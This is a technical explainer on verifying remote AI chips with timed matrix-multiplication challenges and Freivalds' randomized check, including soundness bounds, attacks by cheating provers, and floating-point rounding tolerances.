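# Cheap verification of timed matrix-multiplication challenges for AI chips

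## Testing a remote chip with a timed computation

A timed computational challenge tests, over a network, whether a distant party really has a working AI accelerator, a chip built for the dense arithmetic of AI, such as a data-centre GPU. The tester sends a new problem that only such a chip could solve by a deadline, then times the answer and checks it. The test is practical only if checking the answer takes far less computation than producing it. Replication doesn't meet this requirement. The volunteer-computing project SETI@home, for example, gave each unit of work to at least two machines and compared their results, which at least doubled the computation. The product of two large matrices can be checked with much less computation, and matrix multiplication is also the operation that AI chips do best.

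### What a signature leaves open

Interest in such tests comes largely from export controls. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smuggling has continued. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025, although Jacob Feldgoise, the researcher she interviewed, warns that investigators know only about the diversion they detect. Feldgoise and two colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared ways to locate exported chips, from video inspection to GPS. Only physical inspection and ping-based location verification met their requirements that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Ping-based verification times a signal from the chip to trusted servers and back. Because no signal travels faster than light, a short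 round trip shows that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspection never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pinging. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* also favours delay-based methods and suggests combining them with a central registry of chips.

Congress is close to requiring checks of this kind. Representative Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered to the annual defence bill in June, would give the Secretary of Commerce a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism must reliably show whether anyone has illegally diverted the chips. On-site audits and ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server both count. Computational challenges are not among the named examples, but the Secretary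 could accept other mechanisms that give significant confidence. The Secretary could also record each chip's location and current end-user, and require reports when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, including signs of spoofing. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, backed a slate of chip measures for the defence package on 3 December 2026, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) lists the Chip Security Act among them; as of 4 December it was not yet law. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that Nvidia had already announced on 30 November that cloud providers specialising in AI outside the United States must run its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool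 estimates location partly from communication delay.

A ping locates a chip's device key, a secret number stored in the hardware. The chip signs each reply with this key, and the server uses the signature to recognise the chip. A valid signature is good evidence that something holding the key received the message, but it is no evidence of computing power, because a phone's processor can produce the same signature in a fraction of a second. If a smuggler copied the keys of a thousand accelerators onto one cheap server at the approved address and shipped the accelerators elsewhere, every ping would still come back on time, from the right place and correctly signed. An accelerator whose matrix units had failed would also pass if someone left it plugged in to keep it on the register.

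How hard it is to copy a key depends on the chip and the attacker. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point to cheap, practical attacks on the confidential-computing mode of NVIDIA's H100, and note that NVIDIA treats advanced physical attacks as out of scope. These attacks are a reason not to rely solely on secrets inside the chip, although breaking that mode is not the same as copying a device key. The system proposed in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise does not rely on hardware signing keys as its only defence against counterfeits and tampering.

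A computational challenge requires the smuggler to leave an accelerator behind, because the server at the approved address must return, on demand, answers that take an accelerator to compute. One accelerator could still answer for all thousand keys if the tests came one after another, so the tester would have to challenge the chips simultaneously, at times the smuggler cannot predict.

### The protocol

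The party that performs the challenge computation and claims a result is the *prover*. The party that sets the challenge, times the reply and checks it is the *verifier*. Cankaya uses the same two words for a harsher setting, in which the prover owns the hardware under scrutiny, the verifier wants evidence about it, and the two are hostile states with the best hackers in the world. The basic exchange is the same however hostile the parties are:

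1. The verifier draws a random *seed*, a short string that nobody could have known in advance, sends it to the prover and starts a clock.
2. The prover expands the seed into two large matrices, A and B, by a pseudorandom procedure that both sides know.
3. The prover multiplies the matrices on its accelerator.
4. The prover sends back the product, or a short value derived from it.
5. The verifier stops the clock, compares the elapsed time with the deadline, and checks the answer.

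Only the fourth step has to finish before the deadline. The verifier can check the answer later, on slower hardware. The test depends heavily on the seed being fresh, because a prover that could guess the seed could compute the product in advance and replay it.

Monfared and colleagues describe a more elaborate version. The challenger derives both matrices from a trusted timestamp and a random salt produced by a hardware generator. The worker, a GPU, runs a sequence of multiplications whose size the challenger has tuned to a target level of use. The challenger subtracts a fixed allowance for network delay from each measured time, averages over many rounds, and accepts if the average does not exceed 1/λ, where λ is the lowest acceptable number of rounds per second. A required rate of ten rounds per second gives a threshold of 100 milliseconds. Because the times are averaged, the worker can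 make up for a slow round with a fast one, so the test measures sustained throughput more than the speed of any single reply.

They set out four degrees of trust. In the first, the host computer runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off region of its processor, while the GPU stays untrusted. In the second, host and GPU both take part in a secure channel from the vendor. In the third, the host is physically secure and the GPU is not. They concentrate on the fourth, in which the verifier can trust neither, because host and GPU could then collude and a reading from either would be weak evidence on its own. They call their measurements heuristic indicators of use, not proofs, which seems right for the timing half of the protocol. The checking half can give a stronger guarantee, because a verifier can test a matrix product with a known probability of error whatever the prover's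 hardware is doing.

### Why matrix multiplication

Programmers call the dense matrix product *GEMM*, for general matrix multiplication. Monfared and colleagues cite workload studies in which GEMM accounts for over 90% of the floating-point operations in large language models. NVIDIA's GPUs have special units for it, called tensor cores, which multiply small matrix blocks at high speed. A GEMM challenge therefore tests nearly the same ability that makes the chip worth controlling. A search for hash values, as in cryptocurrency mining, would also keep a GPU busy, but it would run on the general-purpose units and show little about the part of the chip that matters for AI.

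The cost is easy to count. If A and B have n rows and n columns, each entry of the product C pairs a row of A with a column of B:

c<sub>ij</sub> = a<sub>i1</sub>b<sub>1j</sub> + a<sub>i2</sub>b<sub>2j</sub> + … + a<sub>in</sub>b<sub>nj</sub>

Computing one entry of the product of two n × n matrices takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions. There are n² entries, so the whole product takes n²(2n − 1) operations, or nearly 2n³. The inputs hold only 2n² numbers, and each is used in n different entries of the product. A chip can therefore fetch a number once and use it many times, which is why large matrix multiplications (GEMMs) run close to a chip's arithmetic limit, while many other computations are limited by memory access.

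For n = 32,768 (2<sup>15</sup>), the product needs 2 × 32,768³, or about 7.0 × 10<sup>13</sup>, operations. (The figures in this example are the author's own calculation.) If an H100 SXM has a peak rate of about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, it would need at least 71 milliseconds. Real runs take somewhat longer, since no chip sustains its peak. The dense rate applies because random matrices lack the fixed pattern of zeros for which NVIDIA advertises a doubled rate.

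The verifier can check the result without repeating the multiplication by using Freivalds' check, which multiplies both sides of AB = C by a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. Each round takes three matrix-vector products of about 2n² operations each, so five rounds take 30n², or about 3.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations. The full multiplication takes 2n³ operations, which is n/15, or roughly 2,200, times as many. A single processor core sustaining ten billion operations a second would finish the five rounds in just over three seconds, while the full product would take nearly two hours. These figures exclude the work of expanding the seed into the two billion entries of A and B, which the verifier must also do.

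The verifier's saving grows with n, but the chip's memory limits how large the matrices can be. Quadrupling the side to 131,072 would raise the ratio to about 8,700 and the H100's time to about four and a half seconds. At 16 bits per entry, however, the three matrices would fill about 103 gigabytes, more than the 80 on a standard H100, and the test would also measure how quickly the prover can move data on and off the chip.

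The matrices' size is also the reason for sending a seed instead. At n = 32,768 each matrix occupies 2.1 gigabytes, and sending both inputs over a link of ten gigabits a second would take 3.4 seconds, nearly fifty times as long as the multiplication. A seed of a few dozen bytes avoids that delay. Returning the product would also be slow, since it is as large as either input. In the protocol of Monfared and colleagues, the worker returns only a hash, a short fingerprint of the result. But a verifier can only compare a hash with one it already has, and Freivalds' check needs the entries of the product, so combining that quick check with a short reply requires something more than a hash.

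### What a good answer shows

Two quantities describe how much a reply is worth as evidence. The first is the check's *soundness error*, the greatest probability that a wrong answer passes. It need not be tiny if the verifier tests often. With a soundness error of 1 in 32 per challenge and independent random choices each time, a prover that returns wrong answers to ten challenges passes all of them with probability at most 32<sup>−10</sup>, which is below one in a quadrillion. Cankaya makes the wider point with the covert adversary, a concept from cryptography for a party that cheats only while its cheating stays hidden. Because this adversary must escape detection every time it cheats, the verifier needs to catch it only once.

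The other quantity is the *time bound*, the least time in which any prover with stated hardware could have produced an accepted answer. The deadline is the limit that the verifier sets. It has to be long enough for an honest accelerator to answer, network delay included, and shorter than the time bound for whatever hardware the verifier wants to rule out. If no such gap exists, timing the answer adds nothing. The 71 milliseconds above is the time for one chip using the schoolbook method at one precision, so it is not a time bound. Eight H100s sharing the job perfectly would need about nine milliseconds, and some methods multiply matrices with fewer than 2n³ operations.

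A challenge might be meant to show that the answer is correct, that the prover did the work, or that a particular chip did it in the measured time. A correct answer does not establish either of the other claims, because whether AB = C does not depend on who computed C, how, or when. A prover that learned the seed early can compute C in advance and return it while its accelerator sits idle. The accelerator can also sit idle if the matrices are badly chosen. If B were diagonal, for example, the exact product would take only n² multiplications instead of n³.

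A genuine accelerator can also fail the challenge after doing the full computation. It may return one wrong entry because of a hardware fault, or return the right product late because it was running a customer's job. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. The verifier can't tell from a mismatch alone whether the cause was evasion or a flipped bit, so a cheater can blame a malfunction. Cankaya proposes measuring the usual rate of false alarms beforehand and agreeing on steps for investigating alarms. For a timed challenge, the obvious first step is to send another challenge.

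The claim that a particular chip did the work is the hardest to support. A signature on the reply shows that the key's holder endorsed the answer, but the holder may have got it from somewhere else. Monfared and colleagues argue that the timing of GEMM makes it difficult to outsource the work to CPUs, small GPUs or remote clouds. The argument is stronger for CPUs and small GPUs, since a processor that performs a trillion operations a second would need 70 seconds for the example above. It is weaker for clouds, because a rented H100 in another city takes the same 71 milliseconds as the registered one, plus the network round trip. The verifier can catch the substitution only if those few extra milliseconds make the reply miss the deadline.

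## Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, showed in *Probabilistic Machines Can Use Less Running Time* (1977) that a verifier can test a claimed matrix product with far less arithmetic than the multiplication takes. The verifier holds two n × n matrices A and B, and a third matrix C that the prover claims is their product. It draws a random vector r of n numbers and then:

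1. multiplies B by r to get the vector Br;
2. multiplies A by that vector to get A(Br);
3. multiplies C by r to get Cr;
4. accepts C if A(Br) and Cr agree in every entry, and otherwise rejects it.

A correct product always passes in exact arithmetic, because A(Br) = (AB)r = Cr when C = AB. The check takes less computation than forming AB because the verifier computes Br first and then A(Br), so it only multiplies matrices by vectors.

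The check can catch a wrong product with one choice of r and miss it with another. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 1), Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), while Cr is (41, 94), so the verifier rejects C. With r = (1, 0), the verifier accepts C because the zero in r multiplies the column that contains the error, and A(Br) and Cr both equal (19, 43). If the bottom row of C were (42, 51), r = (1, 1) would miss both errors, because one entry is too low by 1 and the other is too high by 1, so they cancel in the sum.

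### How often a wrong product passes

Let D = AB − C. The check passes exactly when Dr = 0. If C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry, say d<sub>ij</sub>, and entry i of the vector Dr is

d<sub>i1</sub>r<sub>1</sub> + d<sub>i2</sub>r<sub>2</sub> + … + d<sub>in</sub>r<sub>n</sub>

Suppose the verifier picks each entry of r to be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and picks r<sub>j</sub> last. The other terms add up to some number s. Choosing r<sub>j</sub> = 0 makes the total s, and r<sub>j</sub> = 1 makes it s + d<sub>ij</sub>. These totals differ, so at most one is zero, and the wrong matrix passes with probability at most 1/2. In the example above, the probability is exactly 1/2 because only two of the four possible vectors, (0, 1) and (1, 1), expose the single wrong entry.

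Drawing the entries of r from a larger set lowers the probability that a wrong product passes. Suppose the arithmetic is done modulo a prime p. The integers modulo p form a field, a number system in which one can divide by anything except zero, so the equation d<sub>ij</sub>r<sub>j</sub> + s = 0 has exactly one solution, r<sub>j</sub> = −s/d<sub>ij</sub>. If the verifier draws r<sub>j</sub> uniformly at random from all p elements, it hits that solution with probability 1/p. Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, a system for checking neural-network computations, state more generally that the soundness error is at most 1/|S| when the entries are drawn from a set S of |S| field elements.

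The division is essential because ordinary 32-bit computer arithmetic wraps around at 2<sup>32</sup>, which is not prime. In that arithmetic, an error of 2<sup>31</sup> becomes zero when multiplied by any even number, so the soundness error returns to 1/2 even if each entry of r is drawn from four billion values.

Repeating the check with a fresh r multiplies the probabilities of missing an error. After k rounds, the soundness error is at most 2<sup>−k</sup> with 0/1 vectors and at most p<sup>−k</sup> with vectors over a field of p elements. Monfared and colleagues use 0/1 vectors in their GPU test. One round modulo the prime 2<sup>61</sup> − 1 gives about the same error bound as 61 rounds with 0/1 vectors. Each multiplication takes somewhat longer with larger numbers, but far less than 61 times as long.

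The largest practical field depends on the hardware. Tramèr and Boneh worked modulo 2<sup>24</sup> − 3 and wanted a soundness error of about 2<sup>−40</sup>, which a single round cannot achieve in so small a field. They ran two rounds, with entries of r between −2<sup>19</sup> and 2<sup>19</sup>. Each product then stays below 2<sup>43</sup>, and since double-precision numbers represent integers exactly up to 2<sup>53</sup>, the processor can add about a thousand products before reducing the sum modulo the prime. More rounds with smaller entries would have saved some reductions, but the extra products would have added more work than that saved.

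These bounds describe the errors that are hardest to catch, and a prover gains almost nothing by making them. (The argument in this paragraph is the author's own.) Suppose a prover skips 1% of the columns of C to save 1% of the work, and fills them with zeros. At n = 32,768 that is 328 columns. If A and B are random, the corresponding columns of AB are almost certainly linearly independent (none is a linear combination of the others). Whatever the other entries of r are, at most one of the 2<sup>328</sup> possible 0/1 choices for the 328 entries that multiply these columns makes Dr zero. One 0/1 round therefore misses this prover with probability at most 2<sup>−328</sup>. The verifier needs more rounds or a larger field only for small errors, such as one faulty entry or one skipped column.

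### One random number instead of n

The verifier can also build the whole vector from a single random number. It draws t from the set S and uses r = (1, t, t², …, t<sup>n−1</sup>). Entry i of Dr becomes

d<sub>i1</sub> + d<sub>i2</sub>t + d<sub>i3</sub>t² + … + d<sub>in</sub>t<sup>n−1</sup>

which is a polynomial in t of degree at most n − 1. Unless all its coefficients are zero, such a polynomial has at most n − 1 roots in a field, so a wrong C passes with probability at most (n − 1)/|S|. Kimbrel and Sinha published this version in 1993. Dumas (2018), in *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud*, sets it beside Freivalds' original 0/1 version, but prints the error formula with its fraction upside down.

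The table compares the options for n = 32,768 and the prime 2<sup>61</sup> − 1. The figures are the author's own calculation.

| Choice of r | Random bits | Soundness error of one round |
|---|---|---|
| Each entry 0 or 1 | 32,768 | 1/2 |
| Each entry any field element | about 2 million | about 2<sup>−61</sup> |
| Powers of one field element t | 61 | about 2<sup>−46</sup> |

The version with powers needs a field much larger than n. Modulo a 31-bit prime, its soundness error at this size would be about 2<sup>−16</sup>, so the verifier might want a second round. It uses fewer random bits, but this matters less than it seems because a verifier can expand a short secret seed into all n entries with a cryptographic generator. Tramèr and Boneh do this, so their guarantee also depends on the generator being secure. The 0/1 version has the weakest algebraic requirements of the three. As Dumas notes,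 it needs no division and works in any ring, including the integers and wrap-around computer arithmetic.

### The cost, and the shape of the matrices

For square matrices one round takes about 6n² operations against 2n³ for the product, a saving of n/3. Rectangular matrices save less. Let A have m rows and ℓ columns, and let B have ℓ rows and n columns, so that C is m × n. The full product takes about 2mℓn operations. One round takes 2ℓn for Br, 2mℓ for A(Br) and 2mn for Cr. Dividing the first cost by the sum of the others gives a saving σ with

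1/σ = 1/m + 1/ℓ + 1/n

The saving is always less than the smallest of the three dimensions, and never less than a third of it. If A is 32,768 × 64 and B is 64 × 32,768, the product still has over a billion entries, but one round saves a factor of only about 64, and five rounds a factor of about 13. For a fixed amount of work by the prover, the sum of the three fractions is smallest when the dimensions are equal, so a verifier that is free to choose should set square matrices. (This derivation and the example are the author's own.)

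Operation counts also understate how long the check takes. Unlike the full product, a matrix-vector product uses each matrix entry only once, so memory speed limits it. *Kernel Contracts* (2026), which proposes a specification language for testing whether numerical routines behave correctly on different chips, reports timings for ten rounds on three hardware platforms. When run one vector at a time, the rounds added 3–12% to the multiplication time for n of 16,384 and above, and 200–2,900% for small matrices. Based on operation counts, ten rounds at n = 16,384 should add less than 0.2%.

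The remedy is to put the ten vectors side by side as the columns of a thin matrix R and compute A(BR) and CR in three thin matrix products. The processor then fetches each large matrix once for all ten rounds. *Kernel Contracts* calls this batching critical for running the check on GPUs, and finds that the overhead falls in proportion to 1/n, as the theory predicts. On a verifier's ordinary processor, the check is still much faster than the multiplication. In timings that Dumas reproduces for 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, the multiplication took 0.65 seconds and the check took 0.01 seconds.

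### Checking against a fixed matrix

In the extreme case, B is a single column x and the claim is that y = Mx for some matrix M. One of the three fractions in the formula is then 1, so the saving falls below 1 and the check takes more computation than multiplying M by x again. Language models do much of their work as matrix-vector products like this one. When a model writes text for one user, it produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, multiplying each of its weight matrices by one new vector.

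The weights do not change from token to token, however, so a verifier can draw a secret r once and compute the row vector u = r<sup>T</sup>M, where the T marks r written as a row. This takes about as much computation as one multiplication by M. For every later claim, the verifier compares ux with r<sup>T</sup>y. The two agree if y = Mx, since r<sup>T</sup>(Mx) = (r<sup>T</sup>M)x, and a wrong y passes with probability at most 1/|S|, by the same argument as before. Each comparison takes two products of vectors, or about 4n operations for an n × n matrix, whereas recomputing y would take 2n².

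Tramèr and Boneh used this check in Slalom, a system for running neural networks with a trusted execution environment. The environment they used, an Intel SGX enclave, was slow and had only 128 megabytes of protected memory. A GPU in the same machine ran the networks more than 50 times as fast, but without protection. Slalom sends the linear layers, which are matrix products or can be written as such, to the GPU. The enclave checks each result and does the remaining steps. For VGG16, an image-recognition network, storing the precomputed vectors instead of the weights cut the memory needed from 550 megabytes to 36, and verified inference ran up to 20 times as fast as inference wholly inside the enclave. For MobileNet, a network designed to do little arithmetic per layer, it ran 3.6 to 6.4 times as fast.

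The same r can serve for many checks as long as the prover doesn't learn it. Tramèr and Boneh show that the soundness error grows at most in proportion to the number of checks. For a network of 50 layers with a soundness error of 2<sup>−40</sup> per layer, the chance of fooling the enclave is at most about 1 in 22 billion. The prover learns from each rejection that r catches that particular error, so a prover that is allowed to keep trying slowly gains information about r.

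Systems published in 2026 still use this division of labour, although it has limits for language models. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured the older design with Intel's newer TDX technology, which protects a whole virtual machine and so removes most of the memory limit. Attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it, produces intermediate matrices that grow with the square of the prompt's length, and moving them between processor and GPU now takes much of the time. The paper's system runs all of attention on the GPU, including the nonlinear part, and uses the secure processor only to verify it. With prompts of 6,000 tokens, it delivered the first token 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as the older design.

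*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts a small protected module beside the GPU's cache and uses the GPU for fast computation without trusting it. Freivalds' check is optional in this design, and the reference implementation omits it, so the paper's results don't show how well the check performs there.

*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) lets an ordinary laptop check a remote server, without a secure processor, when the user wants only correctness and not privacy. It also speeds up the replacement of r. Computing a fresh r<sup>T</sup>M for every matrix means reading the whole model, which took more than seven seconds for a model of 32 billion parameters on the test machine. A vector with only a few nonzero entries would be quicker, since the verifier would read only the matching rows of M, but it would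 miss any error in the other rows. Merbaum and colleagues therefore first multiply M by the matrix of an error-correcting code, which turns even a single wrong entry of y into errors in a large share of the encoded entries, so that a sparse random vector very probably hits one. Anyone can compute and publish the encoded matrix, as it contains no secret. With it, replacing r took about 1.5 seconds but required 256 gigabytes of storage, compared with 32 for the weights themselves.

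For a prompt with many tokens, the verifier instead multiplies each of the claims Mx<sub>1</sub> = y<sub>1</sub>, Mx<sub>2</sub> = y<sub>2</sub> and so on by its own secret random number, adds the results, and checks only the sum. This is Freivalds' original check, with the inputs as the columns of B and the random numbers as the entries of r.

A timed challenge needs little of this machinery, because both matrices are new each time and the verifier can choose a favourable shape. The verifier could reuse B in every challenge and store Br, but this would save only the work of generating B and one of the three matrix-vector products, and it would let the prover prepare for B.

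### Why r must be unpredictable

All the bounds so far assume that the prover fixes C without knowing r. If it knows r in advance, it can add any matrix E with Er = 0 to the true product, and the check passes however large E is. Such matrices are easy to find. For r = (1, 1), any row of the form (e, −e) works, as in the first example's cancelling errors. Extra rounds don't help if the prover knows those vectors too, because k vectors impose only k conditions on each row of E and leave n − k entries free.

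In a timed challenge, a prover that knows r can not only hide an error but also skip the matrix multiplication entirely. (This attack is the author's own illustration.) The prover computes the vector A(Br) as the verifier would, divides it by the first entry of r, writes the result into the first column of C and fills the rest with zeros. In the 2 × 2 example, the matrix with rows (41, 0) and (93, 0) passes for r = (1, 1). At n = 32,768 this takes about 4.3 billion operations instead of 70 trillion. Six processor cores, each sustaining ten billion operations a second, could finish in about 71 milliseconds, the time an H100 needs at its peak rate to compute the full product. An on-time answer would therefore not be evidence that the prover used an accelerator.

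Alpay and Başaran (2026) tested the simpler attack in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*. They propose benchmark records that a reader can re-check offline, without access to the original machine. Each record therefore includes the seed that generates its random vectors, so anyone who writes a record knows r. Alpay and Başaran added an error to a product that was 50% of the product's overall size and that the published vectors cancel. The check's discrepancy was 2.4 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, within its rounding tolerance.

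Comparing the result with that of a second, honest device did expose the change. But when the same corruption was applied to four devices that normally agree to the last bit, all four passed the check and still agreed with each other. Comparing devices therefore protects against accidents and against a cheat who controls only some of the machines.

Their remedy is the Fiat–Shamir transform, which replaces the verifier's random choice with a hash of what the prover has already fixed. The reader now computes r from a hash of the claimed product, instead of using a seed that the record's writer chose beforehand and published. Any change to C also changes r, so the prover cannot fit an error to a vector it knows in advance. With this change, the corrupted product gave a discrepancy of 0.64, and the check rejected it on all four devices. Dumas describes the general rule as hashing all previous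 data and exchanges, which for a matrix challenge would include A and B, or the seed that produces them.

The prover can also compute the hash, so it can alter C slightly, hash again, and test in private whether the new r hides the error. With a soundness error of 1 in 32, it would expect to succeed after about 32 attempts, so an error rate that is tolerable in repeated live challenges gives almost no protection here. Two rounds modulo 2<sup>61</sup> − 1, with a soundness error of about 2<sup>−122</sup>, would make the search infeasible. A verifier that is online during the challenge can avoid the problem by drawing r itself once the prover can no longer change C. The module of Xue and colleagues follows the same order in its integrity checks, freezing the exact bytes under test before any random challenge exists.

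### Checking without randomness

A fast deterministic check would leave the prover no random choice to predict, and theorists have looked for one for decades. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory*, by Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues, surveyed the known methods in 2024. Kimbrel and Sinha's method needs only about log₂ n random bits and still runs in roughly n² time. A method that needed far fewer bits could be made deterministic, because the verifier could try every possible random string with little extra computation. The fast deterministic methods assume that C differs from AB in few places. Künnemann's method, published in 2018, takes roughly n² time if at most about n of the n² entries are wrong, and Bennett and colleagues found a faster one for cases with more errors. They also proved that a natural family of deterministic methods, which multiply D by fixed smaller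 matrices and test for zero, cannot be faster than ordinary matrix multiplication if each test is carried out separately. The methods for sparse errors are of little use in a challenge, because a hostile prover could return any number of wrong entries and a few secret random bytes are enough for a fast randomized check.

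## Rounding error and exact arithmetic

Freivalds' check relies on A(Br) and Cr being equal when C is correct. But AI chips mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, so the two results are almost never exactly equal. A verifier that required exact equality would reject nearly every answer from an honest prover. The verifier can instead accept small differences, choose matrices whose product needs no rounding, or reproduce the prover's rounding bit for bit.

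### Why honest answers differ

FP16, a common 16-bit format, keeps 11 significant binary digits. Its largest number is 65,504, and near that limit neighbouring representable numbers are 32 apart. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, add 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in two different orders. If the first two numbers are added first, they cancel and the total is 1. If the last two are added first, their sum is −65,503, which FP16 cannot represent, so it rounds to −65,504 and the total is 0.

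A product of size 32,768 contains about a billion sums of 32,768 terms each, and a GPU splits the work among many parallel units. The hardware fixes part of the order in which terms are added. A tensor core adds a block of products at once by lining them up with the largest, cutting off the digits that fall outside a fixed width, and adding what remains. Badash and colleagues worked out the block sizes by giving some terms huge values that cancel, then checking whether the small terms still contributed to the result. The A100, from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, adds eight products to the running total, then the next eight. The H100, from the later Hopper generation, adds all 16 in one step and keeps one more bit.

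The rest of the order depends on software. Cankaya (2026) explains in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that a library picks its multiplication routine based on the matrices' shape, the number format and the library's version. Upgrading CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed a language model's internal values by 1–5% on the same type of GPU.

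It can be hard to tell whether hardware or software causes a difference in results. Badash and colleagues report a four-term product that comes out as 0 on an L40S and as 0.0020, the right answer, on an A100. They attribute the difference to hardware, but they also found that the two generations' tensor cores have the same structure. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) reports identical 16-bit behaviour on these two chips, so software may be the cause.

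These differences don't usually appear between repeated runs, although people often call them nondeterminism. Cankaya got identical bits whenever the chip model, software and matrix shapes stayed the same, except in routines with atomic additions, where parallel threads add to one memory location in whatever order they arrive. Alpay and Başaran got bit-identical dense products across 24 repeats and between two cards of the same model, but the results of their atomic routines varied.

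Even on identical chips, a correct product can fail the equality test, because A(Br) and Cr are different sums and round differently. The difference between them is called the residual.

### How the error grows with size

Let u be the largest relative error of one rounding to the nearest number. It is 2<sup>−11</sup> for FP16, 2<sup>−8</sup> for BF16 (a 16-bit format with a wider range but fewer digits) and 2<sup>−24</sup> for 32-bit floating point. An entry of C is a sum of n products, and each product goes through at most n roundings on its way into the total. The computed entry therefore differs from the true one by at most

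nu/(1 − nu) × (|a<sub>i1</sub>b<sub>1j</sub>| + … + |a<sub>in</sub>b<sub>nj</sub>|)

This worst case grows in proportion to n. It requires every rounding to push the same way, which rarely happens.

A typical error is much smaller, by the author's own estimate, which assumes that the products are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. After k terms the running total is about √k in size, so the next rounding adds an error of up to about u√k. If the errors are also independent, their squares add up to about u²(1 + 2 + … + n), or u²n²/2, and the total error is about un/√2. The entry is about √n in size, so the relative error is about u√(n/2), which doubles when n quadruples. Alpay and Başaran cite a rigorous bound of this kind that grows like √(n log n)·u.

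At n = 32,768 the factor √(n/2) is 128. With 32-bit sums, the relative error is about 128 × 2<sup>−24</sup>, or 8 parts in a million. With FP16 sums it would be about 6%, which is one reason tensor cores normally add 16-bit products in a wider accumulator, the register that holds the running total. The 32-bit estimate may be somewhat low for tensor cores. Khattak and Mikaitis found that tensor cores drop the excess digits of 32-bit results instead of rounding to the nearest number, so each step pulls the total towards zero and the errors cancel less well.

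### A random vector that suits rounding

Once the verifier accepts differences up to some tolerance ε, it catches an error only if multiplying by r leaves a difference larger than ε. A random 0/1 vector misses a single wrong entry half the time, however large the error is. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) points out a different problem with using powers of one random number t, which is that the last power quickly becomes too large or too small to represent. With t = 1.01 and n = 32,768, it is about 10<sup>141</sup>, while the largest number 32-bit floating point can represent is near 10<sup>38</sup>.

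Ji and colleagues instead draw each entry of r from the standard normal distribution. In exact arithmetic, a wrong product then passes with probability zero. It passes only if Dr = 0 (where D = AB − C, as before), and the vectors that satisfy this equation form a lower-dimensional space, where a continuous random vector almost never lands.

With a tolerance, the probability depends on the size of the error. Entry i of Dr is a weighted sum of independent normal variables, so it is itself normal, with a standard deviation equal to the length of row i of D (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The check misses the error only if every entry of Dr lies between −ε and ε. If σ is the length of the longest row, the probability of a miss is at most

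2Φ(ε/σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For small ε/σ this is about 0.8ε/σ. By this formula, if the longest row of D is ten times the tolerance, one round misses the error with probability at most 8%, and eight rounds with probability below two in a billion. If it only equals the tolerance, the bounds are 68% and 5%, and an error well below the tolerance almost always passes.

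Alpay and Başaran use normal entries too, but state that k rounds miss a wrong product with probability at most 2<sup>−k</sup>. That bound is too low for errors near the tolerance.

### Setting the tolerance from measurements

Alpay and Başaran set their tolerance from measurements of correct products. They divide the largest entry of the residual by the largest entry of Cr, take the highest value seen over repeated runs, and multiply it by three. They do the check in 32-bit arithmetic, so that its own rounding stays small. These are the highest values, which they call residual floors, for an RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Max-Q workstation card, in units of 10<sup>−4</sup>:

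| Format | n = 2,048 | n = 4,096 | n = 8,192 | n = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1.95 | 2.02 | 1.93 | 2.02 |
| TF32 | 2.71 | 3.56 | 2.86 | 2.89 |
| BF16 | 15.1 | 17.8 | 15.3 | 16.9 |
| FP8 | 16.3 | 17.8 | 16.1 | 17.1 |

The floor hardly changes with matrix size n, although rounding error in the sums grows like √n, probably because most of the floor comes from writing the result out in 16 bits (the author's own explanation). Rounding each entry of C once gives a relative error of about 0.39u in the residual, whatever n is. This is 1.9 × 10<sup>−4</sup> for FP16 and 15 × 10<sup>−4</sup> for BF16, close to the measurements. The FP8 row also fits if the 8-bit products were written out in BF16. If this explanation is right, a verifier could hold a prover that returned C in 32 bits to a much tighter tolerance, but the reply would be twice as large.

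The floors carry over fairly well between chips. At n = 8,192, the floors on an RTX 5090 were 8–26% higher than on the workstation card, while those on a server card matched it. The server card's FP16 floor at n = 32,768 was 1.99 × 10<sup>−4</sup>. Alpay and Başaran then recomputed all 20 of a server card's recorded floors on an H200, a Hopper chip, and all agreed within tolerance. A verifier can therefore calibrate on its own hardware, which is safer than letting a hostile prover supply the reference runs. The check itself doesn't need a GPU. An FP16 product checked on an ordinary processor gave 1.97 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, within the tolerance of 7.5 × 10<sup>−4</sup>.

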